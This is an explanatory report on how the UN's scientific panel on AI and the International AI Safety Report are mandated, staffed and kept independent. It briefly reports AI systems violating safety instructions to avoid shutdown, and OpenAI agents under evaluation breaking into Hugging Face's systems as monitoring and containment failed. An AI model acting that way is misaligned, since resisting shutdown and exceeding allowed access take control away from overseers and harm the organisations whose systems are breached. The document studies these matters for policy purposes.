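# International scientific advisory panels on frontier AI: how they are designed and how far they rely on consensus

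## What a scientific panel does and which ones exist for AI

An international scientific advisory panel on AI is a group of experts who tell governments what research shows about AI. The experts read other researchers' published studies, judge how far to trust them, and write down what they can agree on. Two such bodies work on advanced AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) belongs to the United Nations. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is an expert assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England.

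Governments turn to these bodies because they must make decisions about systems that few of them can test. This problem is greatest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess these systems. The companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for testing their safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. As a result, these governments have little means of checking developers' safety claims.

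A government that acts on a risk now must rely on weak evidence, but if it waits for solid evidence, it may be too late to act. The UN Panel calls this the evidence dilemma. Experts cannot resolve it, but they can tell all governments at once how strong the evidence is at a given date. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, giving every member state the same assessment at the same time helps countries take an equal part in talks on AI, whatever their level of technological development.

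### How a panel differs from a laboratory, a regulator or a summit

A panel produces a synthesis, which is an assessment that draws on existing research or proposals, without new experiments. Laboratory researchers run experiments and report new results. Testing institutes, such as the AI safety institutes that some governments have founded, put models through set tasks and record what they do. Regulators write rules and penalise those who break them, and in negotiating forums states bargain over what they will promise one another. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Panel synthesises and analyses existing research and has no power to set rules or enforce standards. It also doesn't run experiments, test models or serve as a forum for negotiations between states.

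The UN Panel's first thematic brief, a short report on one issue published between annual reports, is a good example of what a scientific panel does. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that use tools to plan and act towards a goal) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts assessed the breach, compared it with wider research on misaligned agents, and distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. Rerunning the agents to see whether they would repeat the attack would be a job for a laboratory or testing institute, and ordering OpenAI to change its practices would be a job for a regulator.

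Because a panel uses only existing research, it must rely on the developer's figures or go without when only the developer has tested a model. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the UN Panel for supporting its claims about AI capabilities largely with evidence from developers or groups close to them, even though its members warn that developers assess their own systems.

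The UN also keeps its scientists apart from its diplomats. One resolution created both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. The UN Panel presents its annual report there. Even the Global Dialogue is far from being a treaty conference, although the co-chairs of the 2027 session will consult governments to seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

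### Findings and recommendations

Some syntheses bring together findings and others bring together proposals, and agreement means something different in each case. For example, the UN Panel's preliminary report includes the finding that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid a shutdown. An expert who doubts this can check the studies. But more studies would not necessarily persuade someone who rejects a proposal that states should pay into a global fund for AI. She may accept every fact behind the proposal and still object because the money would come out of her country's budget or because she would rather spend it on something else.

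The UN has convened both policy and scientific bodies on AI. The Secretary-General convened the temporary, policy-oriented UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in 2023. It finished in 2024 with a set of proposals, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which included a scientific panel. Leila Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, says the group spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a scientifically grounded factual basis. At the new panel's first meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told its members that the Advisory Body's work was "policy-oriented" and theirs was "scientific" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

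UN scientific reports of this sort are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", informing choices without recommending one. The UK government likewise describes the Safety Report as a summary of scientific evidence that makes no policy recommendations. This is hard to achieve in practice. In its preliminary report, the UN Panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which comes close to a recommendation in favour of the panel's own organisation.

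### Whose agreement a text carries

A panel's consensus is an agreement among its own members only. The UN Panel published its preliminary report by broad consensus, which means that members generally agreed on the text but did not each commit to every statement in it. Under a rule of unanimity, one objection keeps a statement out. Someone who quotes a single sentence from a report adopted by broad consensus cannot tell from the disclaimer how many of the experts would endorse that sentence on its own.

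Endorsement is public support for a text by people or states who need not have written it. Guterres endorsed the preliminary report in the press release that launched it, urging all leaders to use its evidence and act together (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). His support may lead more people in foreign ministries to read the report, but it does not add to the evidence.

Government approval goes further than either, because states must formally accept the wording before publication. A government can therefore hold up a sentence that the scientists regard as settled. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states could filter the UN Panel's reports in a comparable way. The UN states in the panel's FAQ, and again in the September press release, that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

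### The two bodies that assess AI

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance that committed them to creating a scientific panel. The General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025, by resolution 79/325, without a vote.

Filling the forty seats was more contentious. According to the United Nations, 117 states voted for the Secretary-General's list of candidates on 12 February 2026, Paraguay and the United States voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members took no recorded position. The United States objected strongly, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither the resolution nor the appointment committed any state to a scientific finding, since the panel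 had not yet made one. The members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029.

The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They had four months until the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. After a three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online meetings, the panel released its report on 1 July. The FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for that month, but the members called this one preliminary. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

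The thematic brief on the Hugging Face breach followed on 21 September 2026, in an advance unedited version, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Social Science Research Council's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2027* lists that meeting for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The UN describes the panel as a standing mechanism, in contrast to the temporary Advisory Body, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

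The Safety Report is older and narrower. At the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair an assessment of the safety of advanced AI. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice describes the arrangement. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the UN advises the chair, but the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. They should aim for consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may record dissenting views.

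An interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, with contributions from 100 AI experts. A second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed. All three cover what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings. The UN Panel also has to cover opportunities and wider impacts, and its preliminary report covers seven domains, including the economy, agriculture and child safety.

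The two bodies are not independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, including for the point that developers control most of the information about the safety of their models. A government that finds the same statement in both reports therefore has weaker evidence for it than two independent sources would provide.

### The older panels on climate and biodiversity

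Both AI bodies have predecessors in environmental science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on the climate, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses research on biodiversity and the benefits people get from nature. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments in both institutions help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states decides on the rules of procedure. At the IPCC, governments go through the summary line by line. This process gives states a stake in the result, but it is slow. An assessment cycle lasts six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, compared with one at the UN Panel.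 The longer cycles also leave time for more extensive review than a yearly report on AI can hope to include.

### The choices a designer faces

Setting up a panel on AI requires a series of choices, and the early ones narrow the later ones. The mandate comes first because it determines which questions the experts may answer. The General Assembly, for example, excluded military AI from the UN Panel's mandate. Someone must then choose the members and decide whether employees of AI companies may be among them. The members have to settle what counts as evidence, in a field where much of it comes from the developers, and how to express their doubts. One way to express doubt is calibrated language, which uses fixed words for degrees of confidence or probability, so that "likely" means the same thing in a chapter on jobs as in a chapter on cyberattacks.

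Once the experts have a draft, they need a rule for what counts as agreement and a way to handle dissent. A strict rule makes the sentences that remain harder to dispute, but it may also exclude a warning that only some of the experts are ready to give. As the Council on Foreign Relations recounts, governments could not agree on a full set of operating principles for the UN Panel, and they passed a resolution that did not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The forty experts therefore had to work out their methods in the same few months in which they wrote their first report.

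A panel's designers must next decide whether governments should approve the wording, which brings delay and bargaining, or receive a text they did not help write. A panel also needs chairs, a secretariat and money, and whoever supplies them may gain influence over the work. Last, the designers must decide how a finished report will feed into decisions. The UN Panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue, which can discuss them but has no power to regulate.

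## Setting the mandate

A panel's mandate determines which subjects the experts may study, what they must publish and how often, who chooses their topics, and whether they may recommend policies. Diplomats negotiated these points for the UN Panel from January to August 2025. The resulting four-page resolution, 79/325, is specific about the panel's subject matter and products but has no clause on who chooses the topics or how the experts should reach decisions.

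### What resolution 79/325 requires

Three of the resolution's twelve numbered paragraphs deal only with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, five only with the Global Dialogue, and four with both. In the first, the UN General Assembly asks the panel to assess "the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence". This covers all of AI, from a program that only detects crop disease to the most capable chatbot. The panel itself narrowed the scope in its preliminary report, where it made general-purpose AI its main topic and focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

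The panel must publish one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The experts have taken this to mean that they may publish a brief at any time, as they did in September 2026, although the literal wording makes briefs part of the annual report. This lets them respond to an event within months. But Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

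The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, so the report's deadline depends on when the Dialogue is held. The experts therefore have only ten months between their preliminary report and their first comprehensive one.

The panel's experts elect their chairs. They may set up working groups and consult outsiders informally, and they update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution also encourages UN agencies to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. It does not give the panel a right to demand documents or test results from companies.

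### How the task became narrower

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gave the panel a broader mandate than it has today. The experts would have looked ahead to future developments, issued early warnings about fast-moving technologies and started targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity.

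The zero draft of 19 March, the first full text of the resolution, no longer included horizon scanning or early warnings. It still asked the panel to identify capacity gaps and "model biases", including by "undertaking analysis". In its commentary on the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) wanted the text to make clear that the panel would not conduct new research. According to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, the first revision of 15 May (Rev 1) limited the panel to synthesising and analysing existing research.

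This wording keeps the panel out of competition with laboratories and testing institutes, but it also prevents the experts from commissioning studies to fill gaps. If nobody has measured how safely a model behaves in Amharic, they can only report that the evidence is missing. They have recovered part of the early-warning function through their briefs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the September brief examines how the mechanisms behind the Hugging Face breach could lead to more serious risks in more capable agents, which is close to the horizon scanning that negotiators had dropped.

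Negotiators also changed the wording on the annual report. The zero draft made it a minimum, since the panel would produce "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report". From the second revision (Rev 2) onwards, the panel's assessments "amount to" one annual report with briefs, which sounds more like a maximum. The Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, had asked in March for quarterly thematic digests and special reports as well.

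### From two committees to one panel

The zero draft proposed a panel of two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of twenty, and the General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of forty, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. The Expert Committee would have overseen all outputs, defined the research areas and assigned the members of both committees to working groups. The ICC welcomed the Expert Committee as small and agile enough to keep pace with innovation, but the experts elected by states would have worked under the Secretary-General's appointees.

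Five days before the zero draft came out, the Group of 77 had proposed a plenary of government representatives, a steering bureau elected by member states, and independent scientists in the working groups. This proposal is much closer than the zero draft to the design of the IPCC.

Rev 1 combined parts of both ideas. It replaced the two committees with a single panel of forty and added a "Plenary on AI", a body under the UN General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The plenary would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the experts. Rev 2, of 4 June, removed the plenary and the appointment committee. Instead, the General Assembly would have heard from the panel once a year. Rev 2 also had no provision for working groups or outside experts.

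Both returned in the third revision (Rev 3) of 24 June, which also allowed the UN General Assembly to hold up to two meetings a year with the panel. The fourth revision (Rev 4) of 17 July specified that the co-chairs would attend those meetings.

| Text (2025) | Structure | Working groups | Meetings with the General Assembly | "Non-prescriptive" | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Committees of 20 and 40 | Yes | No provision | No | No limit in the numbered paragraphs |
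| Rev 2, 4 June | One panel of 40 | No provision | One a year | Yes | Mentions only the non-military scope of the Global Digital Compact |
| Rev 3, 24 June | One panel of 40 | Yes | Up to two a year | Yes | Resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain |
| Rev 4, 17 July | One panel of 40 | Yes | Up to two a year, with the co-chairs | Yes | Limit also covers the panel's activities |
| Final text, 26 August | One panel of 40 | Yes | Up to two a year, with the co-chairs | Yes | Same as Rev 4 |

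The single panel gives all forty experts equal status, and working groups let them divide up a subject that forty people could not draft together. But the explicit power to "define research areas" disappeared with the Expert Committee. In practice the experts set their own agenda because nobody else has the right to, though they have no clause to cite when a state presses them to take up its concerns.

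States do press the experts. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. States can also press them at the panel's meetings with the General Assembly. In a United Nations transcript of one briefing, the opening speaker tells delegates that it is a chance for the panel "to hear your views". The experts are free to disregard these views, but the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference continue.

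Negotiators also weakened the political process that the panel's findings are supposed to inform. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that Rev 3 provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. Rev 4 replaced it with negotiations on a declaration. The final text requires only consultations on "common understandings", which even a good panel report can do little to change.

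### The non-military limit

Rev 2 did not restrict the panel to civilian AI. In Rev 3, negotiators wrote that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and does not touch military development or use. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes this as a clarification. Rev 4 also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that domain, and the final text keeps the limit. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* does not include this change among the notable updates.

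The limit is in the preamble, where UN drafters usually put background and purpose, rather than among the numbered decisions, so a lawyer could argue that it binds the experts less strictly. But it explicitly mentions the panel's activities, and a government that objected to a passage on military AI would cite it.

The panel can assess only non-military uses of AI, and the drawback of this limit is clearest with chemical and biological misuse. The preliminary report warns that advanced AI may allow "novice private actors" to misuse biotechnology. A military laboratory could use the same model in a weapons programme, but the panel could not assess that use, even though the evidence about what a model can do is often the same for private and military users.

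AI agents raise a similar difficulty. The September brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. Armed forces may also use agents, and losing control of those agents could be especially dangerous. The experts can describe how agents escape human control in a company's test environment, but they cannot assess what the same failure would mean in a military system.

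The drafts do not explain why the mandate excludes military AI. Governments with military AI programmes had an obvious interest in keeping forty outside experts away from them, and might have insisted on approving the panel's text if the mandate had covered them. A panel that relies on existing research would also find little about secret projects. This is a good reason to exclude classified systems, but a weaker one for excluding published research on capabilities with both military and civilian uses.

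### Why the resolution has no rules of procedure

The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES set rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, decision-making and the roles of experts. The UN Panel has no plenary, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves, according to Oweke.

Oweke traces the lack of rules in the resolution to a dispute over independence from governments. Developing countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance, and they wanted a larger role in nominating experts. The Global North opposed any channel for government influence. States adopted what he calls a vague resolution "out of political expediency". They agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies and that the UN should provide only administrative and logistical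 support.

Oweke represented one side in this dispute, and "tenuous link" understates what his bloc first asked for. A plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states would have given governments a strong position in the panel. When the resolution was adopted, the Group of 77 (2025) said that it had been flexible and had offered bridging proposals, so Oweke may be describing a later compromise. The drafts support the rest of his account, since the plenary appears in Rev 1 but not in Rev 2 or any later draft.

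The gap in the resolution gave the experts considerable freedom, since no government could use a procedural rule to delay their first report. But it also made their findings easier to challenge. Governments that have agreed to a procedure in advance find it harder to reject a result just because they dislike it. Governments did not agree to the UN Panel's procedures in advance, so one that objects to a finding can always object to the method used to reach it.

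### What counts as a prescription

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The term "non-prescriptive" does not appear in the numbered paragraphs of the zero draft, but it is in Rev 2 and every later text. The resolution does not define it. One reasonable test is whether a reader could accept all the evidence behind a sentence and still reject the sentence because she has different aims or weighs the drawbacks differently. If so, the sentence contains a recommendation, even if it is not phrased as one.

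By this test, the preliminary report makes a recommendation when it calls a UN-based platform for talks "one promising option", because a government could accept all the experts' findings about AI and still prefer to hold such talks among a few allies. The recommendation is mild, since "one" leaves room for other choices. The experts could avoid making it by comparing the main options against stated aims, such as speed or the number of countries included, and leaving governments to decide which aim matters most.

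Elsewhere in the preliminary report, the experts write that realising the benefits of AI while minimising its risks "requires good governance". This passes the test, but only because "good governance" could mean almost anything. Their claim that each step that would close the gaps between countries "requires sustained investment in Member State capacity" is more contentious. A finance minister might accept that her country cannot assess frontier models, but prefer to rely on a neighbour's testing institute instead of paying for her own.

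The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says the incident "illustrates why several layers of safeguards need to be combined", as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. In context, this is mostly a technical claim, although it looks like an instruction. The experts had found that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once, which gives anyone who wants to keep agents contained a reason to combine safeguards. The sentence does not address whether a law should require this or who should pay for it.

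Precaution is a harder case. According to the panel's press release, the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a claim about what incomplete evidence shows, and it is compatible with quite different policies. An appeal to precaution would add that governments should act before the evidence is complete, which depends on how much they are willing to give up to avoid a harm of unknown probability. Guterres took that step when the preliminary report came out, warning that the consequences of waiting were getting worse, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*.

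A panel can be reported as making a recommendation even when its own text is careful not to make one. In the press release for the brief, Qinghua Lu, one of the panel's forty members, said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then attributed this opinion to the whole panel, reporting that the panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted (*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, republished by Global Issues, 2026). The panel could reduce this risk by leaving its members' policy views out of the press releases that announce its findings.

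### One broad panel or a second, narrower assessment

The mandate's breadth reflects what most UN members wanted. The Group of 77 had asked for both the panel and the Global Dialogue to focus on sustainable development. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, has since included sharing the benefits of AI in its priorities for the panel. Many developing countries have little influence over how companies build frontier models. According to estimates in the preliminary report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A panel that assessed only the dangers of the most advanced systems would leave out much of what concerns other countries, such as whether AI tools work in local languages and who gains from them.

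A broad mandate also helps the experts weigh benefits against risks. The same AI agents that speed up chemistry research may displace workers or break into computer networks, and a government deciding how to regulate them needs to know about all these effects. The panel's co-chairs described their first report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded.

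The argument for a separate assessment of advanced AI starts with the UN Panel's size. It has forty members to cover seven domains, which leaves fewer than six experts for each if every member works on only one. The executive summary of its preliminary report discusses losing control of AI mostly in a single paragraph, which also covers fraud, disinformation and financial manipulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts for an assessment of general-purpose AI alone. A narrower body can examine fewer questions in greater depth. It is also outside the General Assembly's control, so it could continue if states decided in 2027 to end the UN Panel or rewrite its terms.

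Supporters of a single panel can rightly reply that it can go into depth through thematic briefs, as it did on loss of control. But a brief on one incident is a poor substitute for a full review of the research, particularly if it receives less scrutiny. Supporters can also point out that the Safety Report got its mandate from the countries at the Bletchley summit. A government that was not there may see little reason to accept the report's conclusions, whereas all UN members had a say in creating the UN Panel.

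Duplication is the more serious objection. The ICC asked during the negotiations how the UN Panel would avoid repeating or contradicting the work of other scientific bodies, such as the one that advises the EU's AI Office. If two panels reach different conclusions on the same question, governments can choose the one that suits them. But scientists would still disagree if there were only one panel, and their disagreement would be harder to see from outside, especially if the members had to agree on one text.

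Two assessments seem better than one if they divide the work. The Safety Report can review the research on frontier AI in detail, and the UN Panel can use that review and spend more of its time on the economy, agriculture and unequal access. Resolution 79/325 does not prevent this. But because Bengio helps to lead both, the UN Panel would have to check the Safety Report's claims against the original studies before repeating them.

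## Choosing the members

The UN Panel has forty members to carry out its broad mandate. Their selection determines which subjects the panel will understand best, which countries will feel represented and how close its members will be to the companies they assess. Combining expertise, representation and independence is hard because much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside a handful of companies in the United States and China.

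### From open call to appointment

Selection began with an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had to fill in a form and send a CV of at most three pages, in English. The call covered AI research, applied work in fields such as health and agriculture, and related subjects such as ethics and governance. Members are unpaid, which favours people whose employers will let them do the work on a salary. Large companies can afford that more easily than small charities.

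More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. When the panel was appointed, the UN announced that three of its bodies had reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN calls this review independent, but staff from all three bodies now serve in the panel's secretariat.

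The Secretary-General then drew up a list of forty. He had to consider expertise, interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. He could not choose UN employees or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats these criteria in its FAQ but doesn't say how much each one counted. Rejected applicants therefore cannot tell whether they lost out on expertise or on geographical balance. This lends some support to the United States' complaint, reported by the Inquirer, about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel. The United States was one of the two states that voted against the list.

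The list of forty candidates came out on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the General Assembly appointed them all eight days later. States voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine abstained on all forty even though it objected only to the expert nominated by Russia. According to the meeting record in UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the Ukrainian delegate suspected a conflict of interest because this expert was "managing a leading State-owned bank". That overstates his job, since Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, is managing director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank. He does, however, also chair Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

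### Who got the forty seats

The UN's *Panel Members* page lists each member's nationality with a short biography. There are 37 nationalities, with two members each under China, Germany and the United States. Nineteen members are women. The table counts members by UN regional group and places the United States and Türkiye in the Western group, where they take part in UN elections.

| UN regional group | States in the group | Panel members |
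|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |

All five groups have members on the panel, but the Western group has about one for every two states and Africa one for every seven. The zero draft of the resolution proposed an Advisory Committee of forty, with eight seats for each group. Dividing the actual panel equally would have moved seven seats from the Western group and two from Asia-Pacific to Eastern Europe and Latin America, and left Africa's number unchanged.

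Nationality is also a poor guide to where a member works. Four of the eight African members hold professorships in Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland or the United States. They may understand the needs of both rich and poor countries, which is useful to the panel. But fewer members deal daily with scarce computing power and unreliable connections than the list of nationalities suggests.

Twenty-seven members are mainly academics, seven work mainly for companies and four mainly for research institutes. The other two are the chief AI officer of a health organisation and Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel. Several members have more than one job, so another count could differ slightly.

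About 32 of the 40 members work mainly in computer science or AI. The other eight are two physicists, a physician, an economist, a philosopher, a journalist, a specialist in AI governance and a scholar of children's rights online. The panel has made the economy one of its seven domains but has only one economist, so it will probably have to consult outsiders on wages and jobs.

### What the nationality limit does

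The United States and China together have most of the world's computing power for AI but only four of the panel's forty seats. Without a limit, researchers from these two countries could easily have filled half the seats on merit, and other governments would have had less reason to trust the panel.

But the limit applies to members' nationality, not to where they work. Eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, although the UN lists only two of them as US nationals, and three others work for American companies or their subsidiaries. In total, eleven of the forty members work for American institutions. According to the biographies, only the two Chinese members work at Chinese institutions. Because American universities and companies recruit worldwide, the limit restricts China's presence on the panel much more than that of the United States.

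The limit of two members per organisation is also weak. Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached it, but it does not cap the number of members from the technology industry as a whole. Two employees from each of twenty companies could in principle fill the panel.

The nationality limit also restricts the panel's expertise. The two members listed under the United States are Vipin Kumar, who applies AI to scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist. Neither biography mentions frontier models. An American who tests such models professionally could have joined only in place of one of them. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song. Song's UN biography does not name his employer, but newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* (2026) identifies him as president of the Shanghai Artificial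 Intelligence Research Institute.

### How many members know frontier systems at first hand

Only one of the forty biographies mentions research on frontier AI, that of Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. A generous count would add five more people:

- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind
- Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, who specialises in AI agents
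- Leslie Teo, who leads work on Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model
- Qinghua Lu, who contributes to national and international AI safety efforts
- Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired the Safety Report

None of the UN's biographies of the members mentions testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but they are only a few lines long and may omit such work. Still, six people out of forty is a small group for judging claims about the most advanced systems, and two of the six work for companies that build them.

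No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. This helped with the September brief on the Hugging Face breach, because nobody on the panel had to judge OpenAI's conduct while working for it. But Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, so their employees on the panel had a different conflict of interest.

Tucker and colleagues criticize the preliminary report for putting frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that they say matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity. If those interests do explain the emphasis, a few leading members must have had more influence than their numbers suggest, because most of the forty work on other things. But the emphasis could also reflect the evidence, or what governments most wanted to know. The panel could show which explanation is right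 by explaining how it ranked its topics.

### Three ways of choosing experts

An open call can reach people whom no minister or chair has heard of. Appointment by the General Assembly gives the panel a claim to speak to all governments, since 117 of them voted for it. No government can put its own candidate on the panel, which helps to keep the members independent. But the process took more than four months, and the list has to satisfy so many kinds of balance that the panel can end up with less specialist knowledge.

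The UN also kept part of a second method, nomination by governments. Developing countries had wanted these nominations to play a larger role, but the resolution gave them only "due consideration". The UN's list of members does not show which members governments had nominated.

The Safety Report relies more purely on government nomination for its Expert Advisory Panel, whose members advise the chair. A government that has nominated an expert is more likely to read the result and has someone at home who can explain it. Nomination also guarantees a seat to countries with few well-known scientists. But a minister may choose a loyal official over an independent researcher, and rival governments will suspect that this has happened. Ukraine's objection to the Russian member was of this kind, and it came before the member had done any work for the panel.

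The Safety Report's chair, Bengio, had authority over its scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). Selection by a chair is the best of the three methods for technical depth, because a chair can quickly hire someone who knows, say, how to test models for cyberattack skills, without considering whether that person's country already has two seats. It is also the weakest for legitimacy, since most governments have no say in who writes. The result depends heavily on one person's contacts and judgement. A chair who is worried about loss of control may underrate researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, even if she tries to be fair.

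The open call seems the best choice for a panel that needs the trust of 193 governments. Its main weakness is that it brings in too little expertise on frontier systems. The General Assembly could reduce this problem by reserving some seats for people who have built or tested such systems. The chair of the Safety Report can remain free to choose its writers because the report has a narrower task, but the report would be easier to trust if the chair published the reasons for each choice.

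### Members' ties to companies and governments

Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Based on the UN's biographies, the four appear to be Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta, Savarese at Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft. They are French, German, Italian and Ethiopian, so none counts towards the limit of two US nationals.

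Some members have ties to companies or governments that are less visible than employment. Among the academics, Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have each co-founded a company that works with AI. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Three members are research partners in a programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre runs with the British foreign office, according to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*. These people serve "in a personal capacity", which means they do not speak for their employers or funders, but they still depend on those organisations for salaries and grants.

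A conflict of interest can affect even an honest researcher's judgment. Helping to build her employer's safeguards may lead a company researcher to sincerely believe that they work, or she may hesitate over a sentence that could hurt the company in court. Readers cannot see these influences, so they tend to judge her by her employer's name.

Barral's comments at a press event in New York in September are an example. Asked by a reporter about warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that AI could kill everyone, she replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. A former Google DeepMind engineer had recently given similar warnings, so a sceptical reader could take Barral's answer as a defence of her employer. But Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, also criticised apocalyptic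 talk at the event, and Bengio asked for a calmer discussion. Barral's job therefore does little to explain her opinion, but it makes the opinion easier to dismiss.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report even when the panel behind it is fully competent.

### What members must disclose

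The UN General Assembly resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, at nomination and throughout their term. It does not specify who reads these declarations, whether the public may see them or what should happen when someone has a conflict of interest.

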